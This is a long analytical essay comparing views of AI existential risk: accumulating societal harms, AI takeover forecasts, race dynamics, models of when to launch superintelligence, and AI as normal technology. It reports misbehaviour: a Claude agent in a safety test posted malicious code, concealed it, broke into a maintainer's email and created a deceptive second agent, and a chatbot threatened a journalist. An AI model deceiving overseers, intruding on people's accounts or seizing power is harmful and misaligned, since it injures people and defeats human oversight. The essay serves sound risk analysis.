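The chain begins when AI displaces workers and wages fall or unemployment rises. Income then shifts towards owners of capital, and inequality grows. Bales bases the next link on work by Peter Turchin and by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. As inequality rises, more people try to join the elite, partly to escape relative poverty and partly to gain a share of its power. Many fail, and some of those try to overthrow the existing elite, with support from an alienated wider public. The resulting unrest weakens the state, which then copes badly with other harms from AI, such as a cyberattack on its hospitals.

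The first step in this chain might not happen, because automation does not always reduce the demand for labour. Bales acknowledges that AI may make workers more productive and create new kinds of work, just as computers created jobs in IT support. Unemployment might then rise only temporarily, though even that could cause unrest. If jobs do disappear, governments can still limit inequality through taxes and benefits. Severe inequality need not lead to revolt either, since angry people can also join unions or elect a government that promises reform.

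Unrest might also strengthen a state rather than weaken it. A frightened government could use AI to monitor its opponents, and Bales notes that AI in public institutions might make a state more capable. Unrest would then not lead to a weaker state, but people would not be much safer, because a state with that much control could become a permanent dictatorship. Finally, a weak state makes another harm worse only if the state is needed to deal with that harm. For example, a software company can repair a security flaw during a constitutional crisis, but it cannot run a vaccination campaign.

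### How this differs from the risk-factor view

A polycrisis that left governments less able to prevent a nuclear war or contain a pandemic would fit Ord's account of risk factors. Bales mentions this possibility only in a footnote. Bales's main argument concerns catastrophes made up of AI's own effects.

In one scenario, unequal access to AI gives a few people, companies or countries a lead that grows over time. Surveillance and autonomous weapons help them keep it, and disinformation makes it harder for anyone to organise against them. In another, competition pushes every organisation to hand decisions to AI, because those that refuse lose to their rivals. The AI systems pursue their owners' narrow interests or easily measured targets such as economic output, and people gradually lose control of the result. If either condition became permanent and left most people with poor lives, it could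 be an existential catastrophe even without a war, pandemic or AI uprising.

Bales's remaining path is closer to Ord's idea, because it treats AI's smaller harms as risk factors for an AI takeover. In a society already suffering a polycrisis, AI systems might have more power to begin with, and people would be less able to recognise and stop a takeover.

Ord's thought experiment of the imaginary button covers all these paths, since removing AI's lesser harms would reduce total risk whether they led to a catastrophe or added up to one. The difference between the two matters more when someone lists the dangers. An analyst who asks only how AI affects war, disease and takeover could miss the possibility that a small group slowly acquires permanent power.

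### Does a catastrophe need a decisive moment?

Ord's definition of existential catastrophe appears to exclude some of these cases. In a passage from *The Precipice* that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord treats an existential catastrophe as a single event that must be "the decisive moment of human history", rather than a combination of events that is "bad in sum".

The MISTER scenario arguably meets this requirement, because it ends in a collapse that begins with the blackouts. The years of manipulation and job losses beforehand made the collapse more likely, so Ord could call them risk factors. On this reading, the accumulative hypothesis is more an application of Ord's framework than a rival to it. In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne likewise point out that AI systems could accumulate power slowly and then destroy humanity all at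 once.

A slow concentration of power is a harder case because there may be no event that a historian could identify as the catastrophe. But if people could reverse it in 2040 but not in 2090, they would have lost the chance sometime in between, even if nobody noticed and no exact date exists. That point would be decisive in the sense that seems to matter most to Ord, who described a ruined civilization in a 2019 talk as "a failed world with no way back".

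It is also possible to define existential catastrophe without a decisive moment. One definition that Greaves considers compares the expected value of humanity's future at two times, where expected value means the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their chances. A catastrophe has occurred between the two times if

V₁ − V₂ > α × (V₁ − V₀)

Here V₁ is the expected value at the earlier time, V₂ is the expected value at the later time, and V₀ is the expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly went extinct. The fraction α has to be large, and Greaves thinks 50% or 90% would be reasonable. Suppose α is 50% and each year humanity loses 2% of what was originally at stake. The first 26 years together would then be an existential catastrophe, although no single year would be.

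This definition is based on objective chances, not people's beliefs, so a society could suffer such a catastrophe without knowing it. The definition only establishes what would count as a catastrophe, but whether AI's harms would keep accumulating, and whether the damage would last, depends on how societies respond.

### Whether societies would adapt and recover

Civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilization, and gives Covid as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. This is a good reason to think that a collapse could spread, but not that it would be permanent, since countries recovered from Covid.

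The MISTER scenario does not explain what would stop the survivors from rebuilding over several centuries. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats recovery as requiring both the ability to rebuild and meaningful control over the future. Bales's paths better explain why recovery might fail, because rulers with automated armies and mass surveillance would have both the means and the motive to prevent it. Accumulating harms therefore seem more likely to become existential through a lasting dystopia than through a collapse.

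Societies might also respond long before things went that far. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh's scenario and a related account of "gradual disempowerment" for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice harms and organise against them. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters more recently went on strike for rules about AI. The professionals whom AI displaces may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. Countries also differ in how they adopt technology, so a uniform decline across the world is unlikely. Jedlička thinks the European Union's protections for workers, for example, might help it absorb the shock.

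The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of an accumulative catastrophe uses a zigzag line to show local recoveries, and Bales notes that a dramatic AI accident could lead to regulation that reduces other harms. But neither shows that the harms would outpace the recoveries, and Bales deliberately focuses on cases where they do.

The history of automation also gives some reason to doubt that resistance to AI would succeed. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good examples of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in a field, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under an old law inspired partly by worries about job losses. They add that AI becomes harder to remove as more of the economy depends on it. However, societies can adapt to a technology without banning it, for instance by compensating people who lose their jobs.

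A more serious problem for the objection is that people usually adapt after something visibly goes wrong. In a commentary on Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's original paper, Vredenburgh uses the financial system to show why they may adapt too late. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual shortages did not prompt stricter rules. The system kept withstanding shocks until reserves fell below a tipping point, and by then the weakness had spread throughout the system.

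Vredenburgh finds a similar problem in deciding when to be cautious. A regulator who judges each new use of AI separately may approve all of them, since each adds little risk and offers real benefits, even if the total risk is unacceptable. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a political problem, but argue that an ideal regulator would also consider how each year of development makes later development harder to stop.

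Jedlička does not conclude that resistance would keep everyone safe. People who depend on AI for their income might come into conflict with people who have lost their livelihoods to it, and fear of what AI will become could cause upheaval before the technology does. The objection that people would adapt is therefore stronger against the claim that decline would be smooth and predictable than against the claim that it would be dangerous.

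### What would count as evidence

If fragility can build up unnoticed, a few years without a crisis are weak evidence that harms are not accumulating. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that gradual harms are harder to recognise and trace to a cause, and that being less visible does not make them less significant. But low visibility is not evidence that the harms exist, and the hypothesis would be impossible to test if it were consistent with any outcome, whether or not a crisis occurred.

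Central banks faced the same difficulty, and since the financial crisis they have relied more on stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop comparable methods for societies that depend on AI. For example, a hospital could test how long it can treat patients with its AI systems switched off. Kasirzadeh proposes computer simulations and monitoring in each sector, but leaves open which signals would warn of an approaching threshold.

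Recoveries from ordinary shocks would also help test the claim that AI's harms interact and wear down resilience. The WannaCry cyberattack, for example, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, according to Bales. The claim would gain support if similar attacks became more expensive as hospitals adopted AI, the damage increasingly spread to other services, and both effects were worst where unemployment and distrust were already high. It would look weaker if places that used AI heavily recovered at least as quickly as others, or if each incident led to reforms that made the next one less damaging. The differences between countries that Jedlička emphasises would make such comparisons easier.

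Slower recovery would not show that a catastrophe could be permanent. Failed attempts to reverse course would be more direct evidence. For example, a government might try to stop using an AI system in its administration and find that it could no longer function without the system, or a ruling group might use AI to survive every election, court case and revolt that would once have removed it.

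## The view that AI takeover outweighs the indirect risks

Fraud, unemployment and disinformation might take decades to ruin a society, and the society might still recover. Some researchers think misaligned AI could end human control of the future much sooner, and permanently. They can accept that AI also worsens other dangers, but they argue that this extra risk is tiny compared with the chance of an AI takeover, so anyone who wants to prevent an existential catastrophe should concentrate on preventing a takeover.

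### The difference in size

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in ten from misaligned AI and one in a thousand from nuclear war. If AI doubled the nuclear risk, the total risk would rise by about a tenth of a percentage point, while misaligned AI already accounts for about ten points. Reducing the takeover risk by a hundredth would offset the increase.

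Ord explained the AI estimate to Wiblin and colleagues in two steps. He thought there was a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that they would lose control of the future if they did. He based the second number partly on an analogy with other animals. Humans, rather than blackbirds or orangutans, decide what happens on Earth because of their intelligence and ability to work together, and a more intelligent system could take that control from them.

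*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that readers should not treat his estimates as precise, because they were meant to show the right order of magnitude. But even if his AI estimate were ten times too high, takeover would still be ten times as likely as an existential catastrophe from nuclear war.

By February 2024, Ord thought the nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire, and funding for work on arms control had collapsed. Governments were taking the danger from AI more seriously, but AI companies were racing harder. He gave no new numbers and said none of the old ones had "moved that far".

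Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, reached a similar estimate by a more detailed route, a chain of six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or military strategy.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them.
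3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause enormous damage, perhaps over a trillion dollars' worth.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each claim a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, for an overall estimate of about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised it to more than 10%. Slightly more confidence in every claim can double an estimate of this kind. Six claims at 61% each give about 5%, while six at 68% give about 10%.

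### The warnings of 2026

In late 2026, two prominent safety researchers made forecasts that cover much shorter periods. One of them, Paul Christiano, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. On 9 September he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He added that these numbers expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise or stable model.

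Two months later Christiano sounded more worried. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a lecture in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". If development continued as rapidly as possible, he said, the chance was "something like a coin flip". A week later he told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slowed them down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) notes that he was speaking as a private citizen. One reason he gave for changing his view was that AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

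Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September, after a colleague resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, Hubinger agreed and put the chance above 10% "within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post, in which he also acknowledged that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that he called the risk from models already in use "low" but worried that AI might soon start to improve itself.

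| Forecaster | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | 100 years | About 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 and 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | To 2070 | About 5%, later above 10% |
| Christiano, 9 September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | 4%; 15% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Above 10% |
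| Christiano, quoted by Wells, November 2026 | AI takeover, if development is as fast as possible | 3 years | About 50% |
| Christiano, interviewed by Patel, November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | Nearer 10% than 1% |

Averaging these figures would be a mistake, because Hubinger's is for extinction, whereas Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems with their own goals "call[ing] the shots", which people might survive. The 50% estimate also depends on a condition that Christiano hopes governments will prevent.

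Critics told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate how powerful their products are in order to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. That is a reason not to accept the numbers on authority, though an employee who admits that their company has no plan for its most dangerous product is probably not trying to promote it. A bigger problem for the comparison is that neither Christiano's statement nor Hubinger's post includes a figure for nuclear war. They strengthen the case that takeover is likely, but the claim that it outweighs the indirect risks still depends on Ord's low estimate for nuclear war, or on someone else's.

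### Whether slow harms have time to matter

The dangers also differ in how they build up over time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) borrows Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays vulnerable, so each year that countries keep nuclear arsenals adds to the total chance of nuclear war. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. If that transition is close, state risks have little time to add up. Spread evenly over the century, Ord's nuclear estimate comes to 0.003% over three years, and doubling it would add another 0.003 percentage points. Christiano's September estimate for takeover over the same three years was 15%.

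Christiano thinks the transition could be close because AI may soon do AI research. OpenAI has predicted that it might have systems that can fully automate this research within 18 months. Christiano guesses it will take between several months and several years. These systems would then build better ones, which would improve AI further. If this feedback were strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade. On that schedule, the chain from lost jobs to inequality, revolt and a weakened state would hardly have begun.

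The argument works against slow indirect paths but not against fast ones, such as a military crisis, which can develop in days. Already weakened institutions also matter immediately, because a regulator deciding next year whether to stop a dangerous project will have only the staff and public trust available then.

The short schedule is also uncertain. Christiano told Patel that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026) reports that he considered another ten years of progress "reasonably likely" before any slowdown. That is enough time for an arms race to become entrenched or for a democracy to fail.

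### Whether people could recover

People have rebuilt after terrible wars, though they might not recover from a large enough nuclear war. Recovery from a takeover would be harder because the AI systems would be working to prevent it. Carlsmith compares losing control of an AI system with a nuclear accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or to outwit the people removing it. A power-seeking AI system would resist efforts to stop it, and it might be more intelligent than the people making them. In the Toronto lecture, Christiano said that Donald Trump would be as ineffective at stopping such systems as an ordinary person would be at stopping the American military.

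This is a good explanation of why Ord's two estimates are so far apart, but it should not count as an additional reason to put takeover first. Both estimates are already for existential catastrophes, which are permanent by definition, so giving takeover extra weight because it is irreversible would count the same fact twice. The one in a thousand is the chance that a nuclear war happens and humanity never recovers, not the chance of a nuclear war.

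Like an AI takeover, a dictatorship with automated armies would be hard to undo. And some takeovers might not be existential catastrophes. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne exclude from that category cases where AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Christiano's forecasts could include such cases, although he considers any takeover the end of human self-determination.

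### How rivalry adds to takeover risk

The comparison between ten percentage points of risk from AI and a tenth of a point from nuclear war leaves out how tension between nuclear powers can change the way people build AI. The tenth of a point covers only the catastrophes that nuclear weapons would cause. Ord's figures allow for large effects of this kind. He attributes roughly 1.7 percentage points of existential risk to great-power war, and nuclear war can account for at most 0.1 of that. The other 1.6 must come through other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and AI, though Ord did not say how much comes through each.

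The loop begins when progress in AI makes a government or company afraid of falling behind. It spends more and tests less, or tries to steal its rival's work. Its rival sees this and hurries too. The systems they build are more powerful than they would otherwise have been, and their makers understand them less well. Each new system gives the other side another reason to hurry.

Ord describes a commercial version from 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot to win users from Google's search engine. The chatbot threatened revenge on a journalist who had written about it unfavourably. Google merged its two AI laboratories and directed them to build larger models and put them into products quickly. Ord worries that such races also make it harder for a laboratory to "pull the emergency brake" when a system seems too dangerous. According to Fortune (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning,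 likewise thinks that companies racing for dominance could be bringing extinction closer.

A race may also favour unsafe systems. McAleese argues that a careless builder is more likely to finish first, because they only have to make a superintelligence work, while a careful builder also has to align it. As an example, McAleese notes that the hydrogen bomb appeared in the 1950s, but nobody has yet generated electricity from controlled fusion. The reasoning holds, but the dangerous version does not always come first, since physicists controlled a fission chain reaction in a reactor before anyone exploded an atomic bomb.

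Christiano is most worried about theft. He told Patel that a laboratory might build a very powerful system, see that it was dangerous and want to delay using it, but China might then steal the system or the methods behind it. Slowing down would then be too risky for the laboratory. Constantin reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security, which he thinks would take months and possibly a year. He admits that few people share this view. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, argues that theft by a rival state would make it harder to stop even after developers had discovered that their systems were uncontrollable.

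Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of AI takeover is 10% today and would be 8% if the great powers trusted each other. Rivalry then adds two percentage points, which is twenty times Ord's 0.1% estimate for nuclear war. Rivalry would match that estimate even if it raised takeover risk only from 9.9% to 10%. A reliable method of alignment would remove all ten points, including the two from rivalry. Those two points are part of both the direct risk from takeover and the indirect risk from rivalry, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

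Nobody has measured how much international rivalry makes AI companies hurry, and the effect could be small. American companies were competing with one another before China posed much of a threat to their lead, and they might hurry just as much in a peaceful world. However, a government could regulate its own companies, and fear of a foreign rival gives it a reason not to.

People who worry most about takeover can accept all of this. Many of them already want international agreements to slow AI, and Christiano thinks that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require international coordination. But the loop does not give them a reason to care about every indirect harm. AI-written spam that makes a pandemic slightly harder to manage would still be a minor concern to them unless it also affected how people build or control AI.

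### Doubts about takeover, and what progress in 2026 changed

These comparisons all assume that takeover is a serious possibility. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways humanity might survive, any one of which would be enough. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems did appear, their goals might not lead them to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any systems whose goals would.

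One way to estimate the risk of takeover is to multiply the chances that each protection fails, given that the previous ones have failed. If each of the four protections had an even chance of failing, the risk would be about 6%. If progress in AI then raised the chance that scientific barriers fail from 50% to 90%, the risk would rise to about 11%. Even certainty that there are no such barriers would raise it only to 12.5%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a sceptic can accept every recent advance and still think takeover unlikely.

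Progress in 2026 has mainly weakened the hope that scientific barriers would limit AI. Sceptics had argued that larger language models would not learn to plan, or that developers would run out of human writing to train them on. In 2024, Ord thought that language models might level off near human ability because they learn from human text, and he took some comfort in their not being inherently agents. Since then, developers have trained models to act as agents, and Christiano reckons that AI made more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than in the previous decade. He told the audience in Toronto that machine learning research is enough like mathematics to see similar gains, although Nichols reports that he also called it "messier" and more dependent on computing power. This progress supports Carlsmith's first two claims, that very capable planning systems are feasible and that people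 will want to build them. It is weaker evidence that AI could outmanoeuvre an army, because military strategies cannot be checked the way proofs can.

The evidence about motives is harder to interpret. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes an incident in a British government safety test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, broke into the maintainer's email and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code. Christiano thinks recent incidents show that training systems to maximize reward can lead them to undermine human control. The GitHub agent treated a person as an obstacle, but it was pursuing a task people had set, and one incident cannot show whether more capable systems would seek lasting power for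 their own goals.

Ord observed in 2024 that language models have read vast amounts of human moral judgement. He thought the difficulty was now making AI care about what people value, rather than teaching it what they value. Success in mathematics does little to show whether developers can do that.

It also does not show whether people could stop a system that did not care. Cappelen and colleagues argue that more powerful systems need more reliable safeguards, and that there are limits to how reliable safeguards can become. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving. A ban would avoid the problem, but it requires rivals to trust one another, so how much protection it offers depends partly on the international tensions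 that count as minor in the comparison of magnitudes.

A sceptic could rank takeover below nuclear war only by putting the chance of takeover under one in a thousand, which is Ord's estimate for nuclear war, or by arguing that his estimate is much too low.

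## The view that AI could lower the other risks

A worldwide ban on advanced AI, if it held, would remove the danger of AI takeover. But people would still face nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, without whatever help AI might have given. Some researchers therefore think AI could be a security factor, one that lowers total existential risk. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a more modest position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as slowly as electricity did, which would give societies time to adapt.

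### The risk of waiting

Delaying superintelligence might be dangerous because state risks, such as nuclear war, add up for as long as the world is exposed to them. Creating superintelligence is a step risk, which people face only once, whenever they do it. If it went well, the system might help governments avoid wars, counter new bioweapons and deal with other state risks. Postponing it gives researchers longer to make it safe, but the world stays exposed to those risks in the meantime.

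In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares this choice to a heart patient's decision about whether to have bypass surgery. The operation could kill the patient immediately. Without it, the risk of dying on any given day is small but adds up, though a more skilful surgeon might become available later. Neither option is safe, so the patient has to compare the risks.

McAleese made such a comparison in 2022, using mostly Ord's figures. Nuclear war, environmental damage and natural disasters together carry an existential risk of about 0.003% a year. McAleese guessed that superintelligence would carry a 50% risk if it arrived immediately, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by one percentage point. On these estimates, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added, so state risks give almost no reason to hurry.

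The better argument for speed is that other new technologies carry step risks too. Ord's estimates of the risks this century from engineered pandemics and other future technologies add up to about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. If an aligned superintelligence came first, it might help people survive the arrival of the others. But rushing to build it would leave less time for alignment, which could cancel the benefit. McAleese prefers what Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This could change the order in which technologies arrive without making superintelligence arrive sooner, though it would take a lot of international coordination.

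### A worked example

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) expresses the trade-off mathematically. It assumes that a superintelligence either causes an existential catastrophe when people launch it or ends all other existential risks. Let *b* be the yearly background risk from everything else, *r* the chance that a launch ends in catastrophe, and *s* the fraction by which safety research shrinks *r* each year. Waiting one more year removes a risk of about *s* × *r*. The cost is about *b* × (1 − *r*), the chance that something else destroys a future in which the launch would have succeeded. The best time to launch is when the two are equal:

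r = b / (b + s)

In Binder's example, the background risk is 0.1% a year and the launch risk falls by 10% a year. Under the formula, it is better to wait until the launch risk has fallen to about 1%, which takes about 22 years if it starts at 10%. The table gives the total chance of catastrophe for several waiting times, both in this example and in a much more dangerous world.

| Wait before launch | Total risk if the background risk is 0.1% a year | Total risk if the background risk is 1% a year |
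|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 10 years | 4.4% | 12.7% |
| 22 years | 3.1% | 20.6% |
| 50 years | 4.9% | 39.5% |

Ord's 8% estimate for other new technologies comes to about 0.08% a year if spread evenly over the century, so the middle column is closer to his view. In that column, waiting 20 years is much better than launching immediately and slightly better than waiting 50 years.

The background risk, however, depends partly on AI. If today's AI makes wars or pandemics more likely, it raises *b* and strengthens the case for launching a superintelligence early. It would be odd to count this in AI's favour, because AI would be reducing a danger it had helped to create. A slowdown that covered military and biological uses of AI might lower *b* and give alignment researchers more time.

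In Binder's model, rivalry could also lead a government to take more risk than is good for humanity. A government that fears a nuclear attack will care about its own chance of destruction, which is higher than humanity's. If it puts that chance at 1% a year, it should be willing to launch AI once the risk of doing so has fallen to about 9%. Suppose a new safety technique cuts the launch risk from 12% to 8%. The government might then launch immediately, even though humanity would be better off waiting until the risk was 1%. Publishing the technique could then increase existential risk.

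### Whether waiting makes AI safer

These calculations assume that researchers use the extra time well. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan also counts advanced AI as a state risk, because a powerful model might escape control in any month it is running. Slower development adds to this exposure and does not by itself reduce the step risk, so it makes people safer only if safety research makes enough progress.

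Gan's numerical scenario uses judgements from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, which put the chance of catastrophe at 75% over 18 months of full-speed development. In the scenario, a regulator wants to keep the risk to roughly 1% a month without delaying any advance by more than a year, because a rival might catch up. No policy can meet both goals unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. If it is somewhat more productive than this minimum, a developer could cut the total risk to 8% by devoting all its computing power to safety at first and then resuming development.

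Bostrom's own calculations mostly favour short delays, but they consider only the interests of people alive today, most of whom will die of ageing and disease if nobody finds a cure. Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if a superintelligence cured ageing. Launching one immediately would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. However, deaths from ageing are not an existential catastrophe, because later generations can carry on. In a note accompanying an online version of the paper, Bostrom explains that he did not address which timing would minimise existential risk. He had argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered that risk. Häggström nevertheless reads the new paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds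 "abhorrent".

### Whether growth shortens the dangerous period

Some economists make a similar argument for speed that doesn't depend on superintelligence. In 2020, Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", in which it has the technology to destroy itself but is not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth would increase the danger at first but end this period sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes this trade-off as accepting more risk each year in return for fewer years of risk.

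Suppose the dangerous period would last 100 years at a risk of 0.1% a year, for a total risk of about 9.5%. If growth were twice as fast, the period might last only 50 years. Even if the yearly risk rose to 0.15%, the total would fall to about 7.2%. Faster growth would increase the total only if it more than doubled the yearly risk.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) describes two ways in which technological progress can reduce danger. It can produce technical solutions sooner, and it can make people willing to pay more for safety, because as they get richer they gain less from buying more but still have their lives to lose. Risk may therefore rise and then fall as a society gets richer, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Stopping progress would not make the world safe, because dangerous technologies already exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude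 that the growth rate that minimises risk is usually above zero and could be high. AI that raised growth towards that rate would be a security factor.

The argument depends on several conditions. First, enough of the danger must build up over time. If it comes from each new invention, doubling the pace of invention means facing the same dangers in half the time, with less chance to prepare for each. Second, someone must spend the new wealth on safety. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, accept that risk follows a Kuznets curve unless an obstacle such as a lack of coordination prevents this spending. Rival governments and companies lack this coordination because each would like the others to pay. According to Aschenbrenner's original paper, a catastrophe may also be impossible to avoid if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research quickly becomes less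 productive.

The philosopher David Thorstad has a more basic objection. According to a summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, Aschenbrenner's model ties existential risk to how much people consume, but the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. Without that link, the model gives no strong reason to expect wealth to reduce the risk.

Growth from AI may also be uneven. In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider an acceleration that affects all sectors equally. AI might instead speed up work done on a computer, such as designing a pathogen or a cyberweapon, much more than the construction of vaccine factories. Their calculation would not apply to that case.

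### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects will come slowly, though they do not promise that it will make the world safer overall. In their view, an invention matters only after companies have turned it into products and people have changed how they work. Electric power took about 40 years to raise productivity noticeably, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around it. AI spreads especially slowly where mistakes could cause serious harm. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice, partly because one of its inputs was whether doctors had already prescribed antibiotics.

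Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people and organisations to stay in control. A company can limit an AI system's access, monitor it, and install automatic shutdowns. Before anyone trusts a system with an important decision, it will have to work reliably in less important settings, where a system that takes instructions too literally would fail. They therefore consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative danger they discuss. They think that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would increase the danger from other sources, because it would concentrate power and leave many users dependent on the same few systems.

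Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning preparations that help a society withstand shocks and recover from them. Some of these, such as early-warning systems, would be useful whatever AI becomes. Others, such as releasing models openly, are risky. Open release would help more people defend themselves, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it could also make a superintelligence harder to control.

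Narayanan and Kapoor argue that regulators know how to deal with arms races in which companies compete by neglecting safety. Steamboat operators, mines and meatpackers all neglected safety until regulation made them bear more of the cost. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise, which lost its licence. Regulation has worked less well for social media, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason for countries to race, since a country that adopts unsafe AI mostly hurts itself, as it would with unsafe nuclear power.

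This argument leaves out much of what worries people who see AI as a risk factor. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI, which they say needs a deeper analysis, so their essay is not evidence that AI leaves the risk of nuclear war unchanged. They are also more concerned with races to use AI than with races to develop it, whereas Christiano fears that developers will build systems they cannot control. Slow adoption also does not rule out a sudden war, because a government that fears a rival's next breakthrough may attack before anyone has used it.

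Their view of systemic risks is closer to Kasirzadeh's. They think inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and the erosion of trust matter far more than takeover if AI is a normal technology, though unlike Kasirzadeh, they think these harms are unlikely to be existential. But to cope with catastrophic risks, they recommend, among other measures, protecting the free press and other foundations of democracy that AI may weaken. If those foundations help a society survive a catastrophe, AI that weakens them is a risk factor in Ord's sense.

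### How the theory has fared since 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified their theory in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), which distinguishes making a product available from getting people to use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users turned to them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the theory, because it predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly.

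The wave of AI results in mathematics in 2026 therefore does not refute their view. Economic evidence matters more, and so far it mostly supports them. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* cites the journalist Derek Thompson's observations that economic growth has been average, American unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable to AI. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians in November, likewise said people were adopting AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

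AI research itself may be an exception, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for customers or regulators. In a July speech, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that AI's abilities in software engineering and AI research were advancing very rapidly. He still thought the theory was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves, and he defended it again in October on The Ezra Klein Show. The 2025 guide had described the field as nowhere close to self-improvement, but acknowledged in a footnote that the theory was more likely to be wrong if it happened. The claim that self-improvement is nowhere close now looks much less secure, given OpenAI's prediction that it may fully automate AI research within 18 months.

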